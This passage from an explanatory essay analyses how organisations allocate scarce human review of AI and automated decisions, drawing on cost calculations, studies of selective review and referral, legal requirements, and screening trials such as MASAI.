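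The organisation could also spend the money on improving the model. Suppose that for 150 a day it can buy data that separates the B cases, which all have a 9% probability of harm, into 30 with 2% and 30 with 16%. The system can then allow the first group and block the second, which lowers the expected loss before any review by 228. The existing reviewer then avoids a loss of 377.5 instead of 422.6, so the better model lowers the total loss by 182.9. This is a net gain of 32.9 a day, compared with 12.9 from the half-time reviewer. Doing both would be a mistake, because with the better model the shadow price falls to 0.41 and the half-time reviewer would avoid a loss of only 75.5.

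Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, studies a similar choice for public programmes such as tutoring, between expanding the programme and improving the prediction of who will benefit. He defines the *prediction-access ratio* as the gain from a small expansion divided by the gain from a small improvement in prediction. Expanding is the better investment if this ratio is greater than the cost of the expansion divided by the cost of the improvement.

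In his main model, the benefits follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the programme can reach a share α of the population, and the predictor explains a share γ² of the variation in benefit. The ratio is then about γ/α. The derivation is simplest when the average benefit is zero. Helping the people with the highest predictions then yields γσφ(z), where z is the cut-off in standard deviations and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve there. A small expansion adds γσz per unit of α, and a small improvement in the predictor adds σφ(z) per unit of γ. Dividing the first by the second gives γz/φ(z), which is close to γ/α when α is small because φ(z) is then close to αz.

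A predictor that explains 4% of the variation has a γ of 0.2. If the programme can reach 1% of people, the ratio is about 20, so expanding is better unless it costs more than 20 times as much. This strongly favours capacity, but only part of the result carries over to human review. Perdomo limits it to goods that help most people who receive them, and many reviews, like those of case C, are worth nothing. Also, in his model, prediction only decides who gets help. In automated decisions, the predictor also sets the default for every case nobody reviews, and those defaults produced the whole gain in the example above.

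*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) studies a problem closer to finding harmful cases. An agency can screen a limited share of people and wants to find as many of the worst-off as possible. A small increase in screening capacity helps at least as much as an equal increase in predictive power if the model explains between 15% and 85% of the variation, the target group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and the agency can't screen more people than the group contains. Better prediction helps most when the model explains almost none or almost all of the variation.

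They tested this on records of 274,515 German jobseekers, with a model that explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. Screening a tenth of jobseekers would have found 28% of those who stayed unemployed for over a year, and screening a quarter would have found 56%. A decision tree simple enough to print on one sheet of paper found only 1% to 8% fewer of the people at risk than the full model. An employment office could work out how many extra interviews would close that gap, and compare their cost with the cost of running the full model. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) analyzes other design choices in the same way, and cites evidence that early-warning systems in Wisconsin schools can deliver much of their value without predicting risk for individual students.

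Training the reviewers is another option. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in the main US food-assistance programme. When AI flags were combined with ordinary review, 25 jurisdictions reached the error target if the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors instead of 80%. If staff instead became less successful at correcting the errors it flagged, 24 did. This small difference arises because ordinary review can still find an error that the AI missed, but a flagged case gets no second review if the correction fails.

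### Two models with the same accuracy

The amount of review a model needs depends on both its accuracy and how easy its mistakes are to find, as *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows for AI agents. The paper's framework fixes the reliability an organisation requires, rather than the budget, and minimises the cost of reaching it.

They gave 16 systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence. Answers below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician, and the rest would stand. If c is the share of answers that stand, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the clinicians' success rate, then

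reliability = ca + (1 − c)h.

The team chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To pass, a system needed a 95% lower confidence bound of at least 76% on its reliability.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the cases used to choose thresholds, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To pass, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its answers to a clinician, and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5 was better at signalling which of its answers were wrong. The published figures imply that about 84% of its unreviewed answers were correct, against about 78% for GPT-5.4. Overall, Sonnet 5 was slightly more reliable (85.6% against 82.8%) with a quarter less review.

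The exact percentages deserve some caution because no clinicians took part, and the calculation assumes that they would resolve 90% of the cases sent to them. Sonnet 5 would still pass if they resolved only 68%, but GPT-5.4 would need them to resolve 81%. Systems also tend to state only a few levels of confidence, so a small change in the target can add many cases to the review pile. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, but Qwen needed review of 61.9% of cases and MiniMax 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold far overshot the target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems across a range of targets.

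The comparison also treats all mistakes as equally harmful and all reviews as equally long. The framework can account for these differences and for severe failures, but this experiment doesn't. A system that is confident about trivial answers and unsure about dangerous ones might need as much review as one with the opposite pattern, but its remaining mistakes might do far less harm.

### How long to spend on each case

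A reviewer can often choose between a quick look and a thorough one. Suppose a two-minute look at case B has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%, like the poor reviewer's, and is worth 3.58, or 1.79 a minute. The reviewer with 11 minutes could take a quick look at B and review D and A in five minutes. That avoids 8.44, more than the 8.05 she could avoid in 11 minutes with full reviews only. Extending the quick look to a full review would take another eight minutes and add 4.07, or 0.51 a minute.

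The standard rule for dividing review time is to equalise marginal values. Each review should continue until one more minute on it would avoid no more loss than a minute on any other case. At that point, the marginal value equals the shadow price. If another minute would avoid more loss on one case than on another, moving a minute from the second to the first would lower the total loss.

This works when each extra minute on a case adds less than the one before. But Radner and Stiglitz showed in 1984 that the value of information often starts flat, so that a little is worth nothing even when a larger amount is worth a good deal. Economists call this a nonconcavity, because a graph of value against the amount of information bends upwards at the start.

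Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes for four identical cases, each with a 5% probability of harm. Allowing a harmful case causes a loss of 100 and blocking a harmless one causes a loss of 10, so the default is to allow. With no time she is guessing, and her sensitivity and specificity are both 50%. Each minute she spends on a case adds four percentage points to both, up to 90% after ten minutes.

| How she divides ten minutes | Sensitivity and specificity | Value per case reviewed | Total |
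|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 minutes on each of four cases | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 minutes on each of two cases | 70% | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| 10 minutes on one case | 90% | 3.55 | 3.55 |

After a review of two and a half minutes, even a "harmful" verdict raises the probability of harm only to 7.3%, which is below the 9.1% threshold, so the system would allow the case anyway. A review is worth nothing until it lasts about 3.9 minutes, and each minute after that adds 0.58. Yet the first row satisfies the rule, because another minute on any of the four cases would be worth nothing and the marginal values are therefore equal. Moving one minute from one case to another wouldn't help either, so a manager who checked only marginal values could leave the reviewer in the worst of the three arrangements.

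The first small amount of information can also be worth almost nothing when actions vary smoothly, as when a bank chooses how much of a payment to hold back. A little information changes the probability only slightly, so the best amount to hold back also changes only slightly. Small adjustments near the best amount barely reduce the loss, and halving one cuts its benefit to about a quarter.

This result does not hold for a case exactly at its threshold, where any information can tip the decision and the first minute is worth as much as any other. It also assumes that a brief look can change the probability only a little, whatever the reviewer finds. But an analyst who spends a minute checking whether a customer has reported a card stolen has a small chance of learning something decisive, and that minute can be the most valuable of the whole review. Quick looks are therefore more useful when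 decisive evidence can appear all at once than when evidence builds up gradually.

The shadow price still works here if the organisation applies it to the whole review. For each case, it should choose the review length whose value most exceeds its cost, and skip the case if no length is worth more than it costs. At a price of 0.50 a minute, a ten-minute review in the example costs 5 and is worth 3.55, so the organisation should skip it, even though each of the last six minutes is worth 0.58. At a price of 0.30, it should do the full ten minutes, and there is no price at which stopping partway is best.

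### Reviews that the law requires

Some cases must have a human review, whatever the review is worth. The organisation sets aside time for these and allocates the remaining time as before. The requirement lowers the total value of the reviews by the shadow price of the minutes used, minus the value of the required reviews. If the organisation with one reviewer had to review all 50 of its C cases, this would take 250 of her 400 minutes, and the loss she avoids each day would fall from 422.6 to 231.5.

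That figure leaves out much of the purpose of such laws, which is to let people contest a decision and give their side. Someone who asks for a review may also bring facts the system never had, so the review can be worth more than the system's estimate.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that national or EU law authorises. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, people can still demand human intervention, so the organisation needs to reserve enough reviewer time for those who ask.

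As adopted in 2024, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and to disregard or override their output. It doesn't generally require a person to check each decision, so an organisation can choose which ones to review. When AI is used to identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, however, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Most global companies will have to comply with the Act's rules for high-risk systems by December 2027, according to *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026).

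Colorado is more specific about the review itself. Its law on automated decisions takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The state adopted detailed rules on November 19, 2026, which Staney (2026) describes for employers in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. If a rejected job applicant asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, without using AI. In early December the rules were not yet final, and a court order had suspended enforcement until two weeks after a ruling in a case brought by the AI company xAI. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the statute requires review only as far as is commercially reasonable, so a shortage of reviewers may reduce how much review an employer must provide.

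The Colorado rules also affect how long a review takes. They presume that an AI score influenced a hiring decision if the person deciding saw it. According to Staney, an employer who disputes this can point to evidence that the person analysed substantial other information and had the time reasonably necessary to do so. An employer who wants to rely on human judgement must therefore give each applicant a fairly thorough review, and can't divide the same hours among twice as many people.

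### Groups that get few reviews

Ranking by value can leave some groups with hardly any human review. If a bank counts only its own losses, wrongly blocking a poor customer's $40 grocery payment costs it very little, so such payments rank last. A group can also get less review because reviewers judge its cases less accurately, which makes each review worth less. Some people would object even if the estimates of value were perfect, because they think everyone has an equal claim to a human hearing.

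The first of these problems comes from how the bank measures loss. If it counted the harm to the customer, who may go without food that evening, the payment would move up the list. Ranking by value can also favour people about whom the model has little data. *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lender with $2,000. Each loan costs $400, and the lender can first investigate any applicant for $50. Five of the 13 applicants have detailed credit histories, and a loan to any of them has an expected social value of $750. The other eight have no formal history. A loan would be worth $1,000 for half of them and nothing for the other half, and the lender can tell them apart only by investigating.

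Without investigating anyone, the lender makes five loans to the people with credit histories, for a total value of $3,750. If it spends $400 investigating the other eight, it expects to find four good borrowers and can lend them the remaining $1,600, for a total value of $4,000. So under the best plan, the lender investigates and lends to only people whom the usual method would have turned away. It would learn nothing new by investigating the five with good histories.

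This depends on the lender knowing how uncertain it is. If its model wrongly put the value of lending to each of the eight at exactly $500, investigating them would seem useless, and they would get neither reviews nor loans. Cai and colleagues suggest learning the possible results by first screening a small random sample of applicants.

An organisation can also guarantee each group a minimum number of review minutes. In the Lagrangian, a group's minimum adds a second multiplier, μ, which lowers the value per minute that its cases must exceed to be reviewed from λ to λ − μ. Suppose all the A cases in the earlier example come from customers who have only recently opened an account, and the organisation guarantees them 100 minutes a day. Each of those minutes avoids a loss of 0.41, when it could have avoided 0.76 on B cases. The guarantee therefore increases losses by 0.36 a minute, or about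 36 a day, which managers can weigh against its fairness.

The effect of a guaranteed minimum depends on what it measures. Guaranteeing 100 minutes to a group of C cases would use up the time without changing any decision, and if reviewers had the final say, it would slightly harm the organisation. Cai and colleagues set the minimum in terms of the benefit a group receives, although their method also works with a minimum number of loans. For human review, the equivalent is a minimum avoided loss for each group. An organisation can meet it only by finding reviews that help the people concerned, or by training reviewers until their reviews do.

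## How simpler ranking rules compare

Calculating the value of a review requires estimates of the losses and of the reviewers' accuracy. An organisation can avoid this work by ranking cases on a simpler number, usually one its model already produces. The table applies five common rules to cases A to D, assuming all four reviews take equally long. The probability of harm is 1% in A, 9% in B, 50% in C and 0.5% in D, and allowing a harmful case does 100 times as much damage in D as in the others.

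| Rule | Cases that come first | Order | Loss avoided by two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence | The model gives its preferred answer the lowest probability | C, B, A, D | 7.65 |
| Highest entropy | The model's probabilities are the most spread out | C, B, A, D | 7.65 |
| Highest risk | Harm is most probable | C, B, A, D | 7.65 |
| Distance to the threshold | The probability of harm is closest to the decision threshold | B, D, A, C | 12.10 |
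| Expected disagreement | The reviewer is most likely to reject the default action | D, C, B, A | 4.45 |
| Full value | A review lowers the expected loss the most | B, D, A, C | 12.10 |

Entropy is Shannon's measure of uncertainty. With two possible answers, it is highest when each has a probability of 50% and falls as either becomes more likely, so it ranks cases for review in the same order as confidence does. The two rankings can differ when there are more answers. A model that gives three diagnoses probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% is as confident as one that gives them 50%, 25% and 25%, but the second has higher entropy.

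Ranking by confidence or entropy leaves out the losses, so it puts case D last. It also puts C first, although reviewing C is worth nothing. Ranking by risk has the same faults, and multiplying the probability of harm by the loss doesn't fix them. The product is 50 for both C and D and only 9 for B, because it measures the expected harm of allowing each case, even though the system already blocks C and D.

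Ranking by expected disagreement accounts for how often the reviewer would reject the default, but not for how much her disagreement is worth. She would reject the default in 52.5% of cases like C, where following her would do slight damage, and in only 12.7% of cases like B, where her verdict is worth the most.

Ranking cases by distance to the threshold gives the right order here, partly by luck. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so the rule does not account for their size. It also treats both sides of the threshold alike. With the losses of case B and the same reviewer, reviewing a case five percentage points above the threshold is worth 6.75, while reviewing one five points below it is worth 3.20. The rule also ranks a case right on the threshold first, even if it is of a kind that no available reviewer can judge.

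The simple rules often agree, which helps explain how well some of them perform. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, so the cases with the lowest confidence are the closest to it. If the losses are the same in every case and all the probabilities are below the threshold, the riskiest cases are the closest to it. Ranking by risk then gives the same order as ranking by the full value, provided the reviewer is equally accurate on all cases.

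### Chest X-rays with three sets of losses

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* compares several of these rules with the full value. In an earlier study, five radiologists had recorded whether each of 500 chest X-rays showed each of five conditions, such as fluid around the lungs. An image model estimated the probability of each condition in each X-ray. For each of the 25 pairings of a radiologist with a condition, the researchers treated the majority opinion of the other four radiologists as the truth. They used 30% of the images to calibrate the model and the remaining 350 or so for the comparison.

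Each rule ranked the images using only what the system would know before a review. To calculate the full value of a review, the system predicted the radiologist's possible answers and how much each would change the probability of disease. It then used the radiologist's recorded answer for the selected images and kept the model's decision for the rest.

The researchers repeated this with three sets of losses. In the first, both errors were equally bad. In the second, missing a disease was five times as bad as a false alarm, and in the third it was the other way round. The table gives the average loss avoided per 100 images in points, where one point is the loss from the less serious error.

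| Worse error | Share reviewed | Full value | Threshold distance | Entropy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 4.59 | 3.95 | 3.95 | 1.84 |
| Neither | 20% | 16.38 | 14.38 | 14.38 | 7.61 |
| Missed disease | 5% | 5.14 | 4.90 | 4.29 | 3.13 |
| Missed disease | 20% | 19.14 | 18.89 | 14.86 | 10.89 |
| False alarm | 5% | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| False alarm | 20% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

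When the errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and many of the model's probabilities lie near it, so a radiologist's answer can change many decisions. Threshold distance finds the images near the threshold, and the full value also estimates which of them the radiologist would move across it. At a 5% budget, the full value did better than threshold distance in 20 of the 25 combinations and worse in two. Entropy did exactly as well as threshold distance because the two rules rank images identically when the threshold is 50%.

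When missing a disease is worse than a false alarm, the threshold drops to one in six. The model's probability is above that for most images, so it calls most of them diseased by default. Review is likely to change the decision only for images with probabilities close to one in six, and ranking by distance from the threshold selects those images. It tied with the full value of information in 22 combinations at a 5% budget. Ranking by entropy does worse because it still favours images near 50%.

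When a false alarm is worse, the threshold is five in six, and few images have probabilities near it. In 18 of the 25 combinations, the estimated value of review was zero for every image, so even a perfect ranking could have gained very little.

In the same data, disagreement is a poor guide because the radiologist's answer may not change the best action. Among the tenth of images on which the radiologist and the model disagreed most, the researchers estimated that the answer would leave the best action unchanged for 11% with equal losses, 28% when a missed disease was worse, and 97% when a false alarm was worse. Ranking images by how much the radiologist's answer would improve the prediction, regardless of the losses, also worked poorly. With equal losses and a 5% budget, it avoided 2.09 points, barely more than random choice.

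These gains are larger than most organisations could expect. With equal losses, reviewing half of the images removed about 33 errors per 100, so the model alone must have been wrong on at least a third of the images. A better model would leave much less to correct. Some of the gain may also not come from the radiologists, because the formula that combined their answers with the model's probabilities could also correct a systematic bias in the model.

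The size of the advantage also depends on the model and the readers. The researchers repeated the test with six versions of the model and eight radiologists, which made 240 combinations. With equal losses and a 5% budget, the full value's lead over threshold distance almost vanished (4.07 points against 4.03). When a missed disease was worse, its lead grew from 0.24 to 0.79 points. The full calculation may therefore not have its largest advantage when losses are equal.

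Its lead over machine-learned alternatives is also uncertain. A classifier trained to predict directly whether a review would improve the outcome avoided only 1.52 points with equal losses and a 5% budget. After the researchers rebuilt it as a small decision tree, it avoided 3.98 points under the same conditions.

Ranking by full value with the wrong losses can do worse than a simpler rule that ignores losses. In another test, images were ranked by full value under equal losses, although a missed disease was really five times as bad. At a 20% budget, this ranking selected none of the images that the correct losses would have selected. It avoided about 12.5 points of loss, compared with 19.1 for the correct losses and 14.9 for entropy, which doesn't use losses.

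### Errors that a reviewer can repair

A reviewer may recognise that something is wrong without being able to correct it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this when ranking AI-written answers for review. Its score multiplies the estimated probability that an answer is wrong by repairability and severity, then divides by the cost of the review. Repairability is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures whether the available evidence shows what needs correcting, and the other whether there is one clear correction.

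One test of the new score used 720 constructed answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half were correct, and half contained one of five kinds of planted error. When reviewers could check 144 answers (20%), ranking by risk alone left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by the new score left 60.0%. No ranking could have left less than 60%, because there were 360 wrong answers and only 144 reviews.

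The two rankings put different wrong answers in front of reviewers, though. The researchers counted an error as repaired only if a reviewer saw it and a fixed rule could correct it from the evidence. With the same number of reviews, ranking by risk led to about 43 repairs and left 88.1% of the wrong answers unrepaired, while the new score led to about 102 repairs and left 71.6% unrepaired.

Much of this result follows from how the researchers built the benchmark. They set the repairability and severity of each kind of error by hand and wrote the rules that decided which errors counted as repairable. The last column below shows the outcome of those rules in one run.

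| Planted error | Repairability | Severity | Product | Errors that the rules could repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 60 of 60 |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 32 of 60 |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 60 of 60 |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 0 of 120 |
| Distorted scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 0 of 60 |

The three kinds of error with the highest products are the only ones the repair rules could fix. A ranking by these products is therefore bound to do well if it can recognise the kinds of error. Park and colleagues acknowledge this connection, and point out that the repair rules don't reuse the repairability numbers.

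The advantage can disappear if the hand-set numbers are somewhat different. With 0.2 added to both components of repairability, the new score left 88.8% unrepaired, slightly more than the 88.1% for risk alone. This is probably because wrong conclusions then have a product of 0.7 × 0.6 × 3, or 1.26, which moves them ahead of wrong numbers. The new score still won in all 1,000 trials with random changes of up to 0.1, and in 84% of trials with changes of up to 0.3. It also won when only 5% to 30% of the answers were wrong, which is closer to real use than 50%.

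Whether repairability should count at all depends on what reviewers are allowed to do. The benchmark gives no credit for withholding a wrong answer or passing it to someone else. If reviewers can withhold answers, they can prevent the harm from a wrong conclusion without knowing the right one. The two rankings would then stop almost the same number of wrong answers, and ranking by risk would be better at stopping the serious ones. Ranking by risk left 54.9% of the severity-weighted wrongness unreviewed, compared with 66.8% for the new score. Repairability matters much more for a support team that has to send every customer a correct reply.

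### Extra reviews of scientific papers

Scientific conferences usually have a few more reviews available than they need to give every paper the minimum number. In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026) propose assigning the extra reviews to papers near the acceptance boundary, which is the threshold-distance rule. Because nobody knows which papers are borderline before anyone has read them, they had a language model compare 20,000 pairs of papers and combined the results into a ranking of 1,000 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

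The borderline group was the 30% of papers around the acceptance cut-off. Of the papers that the language model placed in this group, 41% belonged there according to the human scores and decisions, compared with 30% for a random choice. For a conference with 30,000 submissions and 9,000 extra reviews, using the model would send about 990 more reviews to truly borderline papers than choosing at random.

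To estimate what those reviews would achieve, the researchers removed one review at a time from papers that had at least four, and checked whether a statistical model's predicted decision changed. The predicted decision changed 2.4 percentage points more often for borderline papers than for others. Multiplying 990 by 0.024 gives about 24 better decisions. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.3 to 4.5 points, so the gain could be anywhere from 3 to 45 decisions, even if the 41% is exactly right. The calculation also counts every changed decision as an improvement, although an extra review can turn a good decision into a bad one.

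The ranking would cost about $1,800 to $3,600 for the whole conference, so even 24 better decisions might justify it. But that also depends on how much each decision matters. Swapping two papers on either side of the cut-off may lose little, because they are probably of similar quality, while rejecting an outstanding paper loses a lot. Epstein and colleagues discuss the view that a conference should above all avoid missing its best papers. They reply that extra reviews change the most decisions near the cut-off, and that the conference can identify its best papers later, when it gives awards, though that doesn't help an outstanding paper it has already rejected.

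*When Should Humans Step In?* considers which aspects of a paper a person should assess after a language model has scored all ten, from originality to clarity. Its rule favours an aspect if human judgements of it vary in ways the AI can't predict and that variation helps to predict the paper's final score. Across 3,408 ICLR papers and three language models, combining human judgements of three aspects with the AI's scores predicted the final score almost as well as human judgements of all ten, with average errors within 0.013 points of each other. The average error with all ten human judgements was about 0.5 on a ten-point scale, compared with about 0.7 for the AI's scores alone with the best-studied of the three models.

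The simpler rules did much worse. Choosing the two aspects on which the AI and the human would probably disagree most increased the error by 0.08 to 0.14 points compared with the full rule. A large disagreement can be entirely predictable. If the AI always scores clarity two points too high, software can subtract the two points without asking anyone. Choosing aspects only by how strongly they relate to the final score was significantly worse than choosing at random in 11 of 18 tests, possibly because the AI can already predict how people would score those aspects.

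But the full rule chose the same three aspects for every submission: the evidence for the claims, originality and significance. Once the calculation had identified these three, a conference could put them on a form and do just as well without calculating anything for each submission. Rules that chose different aspects for different submissions did slightly worse on the real data. They helped only in a simulation where the most informative aspects differed between submissions.

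The human judgements in these tests came from the same reviews as the scores they were used to predict, which makes prediction easier. When the researchers used the judgements from one review to predict the scores of the others, two aspects still recovered 86% to 94% of the improvement available from all ten, down from 92% to 96%.

### People who check an AI's uncertain answers

The studies above used recorded or constructed cases, so reviewers' effort and judgement could not change in response to the cases they received. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a live experiment in which members of the public judged whether factual statements were true. An AI, GPT-4o, gave each statement a calibrated probability of being true, without the internet search that participants could use.

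In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and saw the AI's probability every time. They were more accurate than the AI when its probability was between 0.33 and 0.69. At 0.5, for example, they were right 62% of the time, while the AI could do no better than 50%. Outside that range, they would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI.

The researchers then tried several arrangements with new participants.

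| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| People for uncertain statements without its probability, AI for the rest | 74.7% |
| People for uncertain statements with its probability, AI for the rest | 74.9% |

Sending people the cases where the AI was least confident worked best, and showing them the AI's probability for those cases made no clear difference. Ranking by confidence makes sense here because both kinds of error count equally. The experiment also shows that a ranking needs a cutoff. Participants had the final say, so having them review the AI's confident answers made the results worse, even before counting the time they spent.

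Overconfidence seems to have been the main cause. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 0.5 probability of being true, although Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this had little effect on the quality of their judgements.

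The range from 0.33 to 0.69 applies only to these people and this task. Professional fact-checkers might improve on the AI over a wider range, and a model that could search the internet might leave people less to add. The experiment also didn't fix the number of reviews. The researchers chose the range that maximised accuracy, so the results don't show which statements to check first if people have time for only half of them.

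### Live trials in breast screening

The best field evidence comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, described by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. For half of the women in the trial, AI software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each level. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

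The trial's final results, published in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), cover about 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between a clear screening result and the next screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, the AI group also needed 44.2% fewer readings, and screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, compared with 5.0 in the other.

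The lower rate of interval cancers could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI support. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20% in exchange for the saved work, so the trial met its goal. It shows that the hospital could skip nearly half of its readings without a large increase in missed cancers.

The trial doesn't show how many of the extra detections came from the ranking. Radiologists in the AI group also saw the risk scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Removing second readings is unlikely to find more cancers by itself, so the extra detections probably came mainly from the scores and marks. The trial also had no group in which the same number of second readings went to women chosen at random or by another rule. Other trials don't isolate the effect of ranking either.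 ScreenTrustCAD, which the systematic review also covers, replaced one of the two radiologists with AI for every scan without reducing detection, so it didn't test which scans most need a second radiologist.

Ranking by risk should work in screening because the losses are similar for most women, and nearly all of them have a probability of cancer too low to justify calling them back. The riskiest scans are therefore also the closest to the threshold. MASAI treated the 1% of women with the highest scores differently. Radiologists had instructions to call them back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, which in effect made calling back the default for that group.

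Risk is a less reliable guide to which cancers the first radiologist will miss, and a second reading matters for those cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study, compared an older and a newer version of the software. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would still have had only one reader.

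A second reading wouldn't have found all of those cancers. Lång and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. For many of the others, a different kind of test would be more useful than another look at the same image. Gudmundsson (2026) explains in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* that magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) finds more tumours but takes too many resources to offer to everyone.

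The ScreenTrustMRI trial, published in December 2026, used AI to select women for these scarce scans. The women had normal mammograms, but the software rated their risk of cancer as high. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among the selected women who had an MRI as among those who didn't. The extra test was evidently valuable for this group. A trial would have to give the same number of MRI scans to women selected by a different rule to show whether ranking by risk was the best way to choose them.

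## Reviewers whose accuracy depends on their workload

A reviewer who has to check twice as many cases in an hour will usually check each one less well. The total value of her reviews is then not the sum of the values each would have alone, because every extra case makes her less accurate on the others.

Suppose all her cases are like case B, which has a 9% probability of harm. Her sensitivity and specificity are both 95% when she reviews six cases an hour, and both fall by three percentage points with each additional case per hour.

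| Cases in the hour | Sensitivity and specificity | Value per review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 95% | 8.10 | 48.57 |
| 8 | 89% | 7.01 | 56.07 |
| 10 | 83% | 5.92 | 59.23 |
| 11 | 80% | 5.38 | 59.18 |
| 15 | 68% | 3.21 | 48.12 |

She should stop at ten reviews, because an eleventh is worth 5.38 but lowers the value of each of the other ten by 0.543, or 5.43 in total. If she did fifteen reviews, she would avoid less loss than if she did six.

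Spare time is not a good enough reason to send the reviewer another case, especially a low-value one. If a case like A takes as much of her attention as a case like B, adding one to the first six B cases avoids a further loss of 0.13 but reduces the value of the other reviews by 3.26.

### The referral index

Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, show how to choose how many cases to refer to a person and which ones. They assume that an automated system decides some cases in a batch and refers the rest to a person, who makes the final decision on those. Her sensitivity s(w) and specificity t(w) depend on w, the number of cases she receives.

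If the system decides a case itself, the expected loss is min(pL, (1 − p)c), as before. If the person decides it, the expected loss is

p(1 − s(w))L + (1 − p)(1 − t(w))c + r,

where r is the cost of referring a case. The first term is the harm she misses and the second is the cost of her false alarms. The *referral index* R(p, w) is the system's expected loss minus the person's. When r is zero, it equals the value of review by someone with the final say, calculated with her accuracy at workload w. It can be negative.

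The total expected loss for the batch is the loss if the system decided everything, minus the sum of the indices of the referred cases. The first term doesn't depend on which cases the system refers. Once w is fixed, so are s(w) and t(w), and each index depends only on its own case. The best choice is therefore to refer the w cases with the highest indices.

The algorithm now only has to choose the workload, w. For each possible w, it calculates every case's index, ranks the cases and adds up the top w indices. It then picks the w with the largest sum. A batch of 1,000 cases needs at most a million index calculations, which a computer can do quickly.

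The table shows the algorithm applied to cases A to D, with r set to zero. Kaza and colleagues use the same losses for every case, but their proof also works when losses differ, as they do here.

| Workload | Sensitivity | Specificity | A | B | C | D | Sum of the top w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 97% | 0.65 | 8.28 | 2.35 | 7.15 | 8.28 |
| 2 | 90% | 95% | 0.41 | 7.65 | −0.25 | 4.45 | 12.10 |
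| 3 | 85% | 93% | 0.16 | 7.01 | −2.85 | 1.75 | 8.92 |
| 4 | 80% | 91% | −0.09 | 6.38 | −5.45 | −0.95 | −0.11 |

The best plan is to refer B and D. Someone who measured the reviewer's accuracy on single cases and added up the first row would expect four reviews to avoid a loss of 18.43, but the reviews would actually do slight harm. The order of the cases also changes with the workload, so a single ranking made in advance can't work for every workload. C ranks above A when the reviewer has one case and below it when she has two, and with four cases A ranks above D.

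The method needs only the reviewer's two accuracy curves and no theory of how she thinks. But it assumes that her error rates at a given workload are the same for all cases. The index favours cases near the decision threshold. If those are also hard for people, error rates measured on an ordinary mix of cases will overstate the value of referral.

### A test on a simulated radar screen

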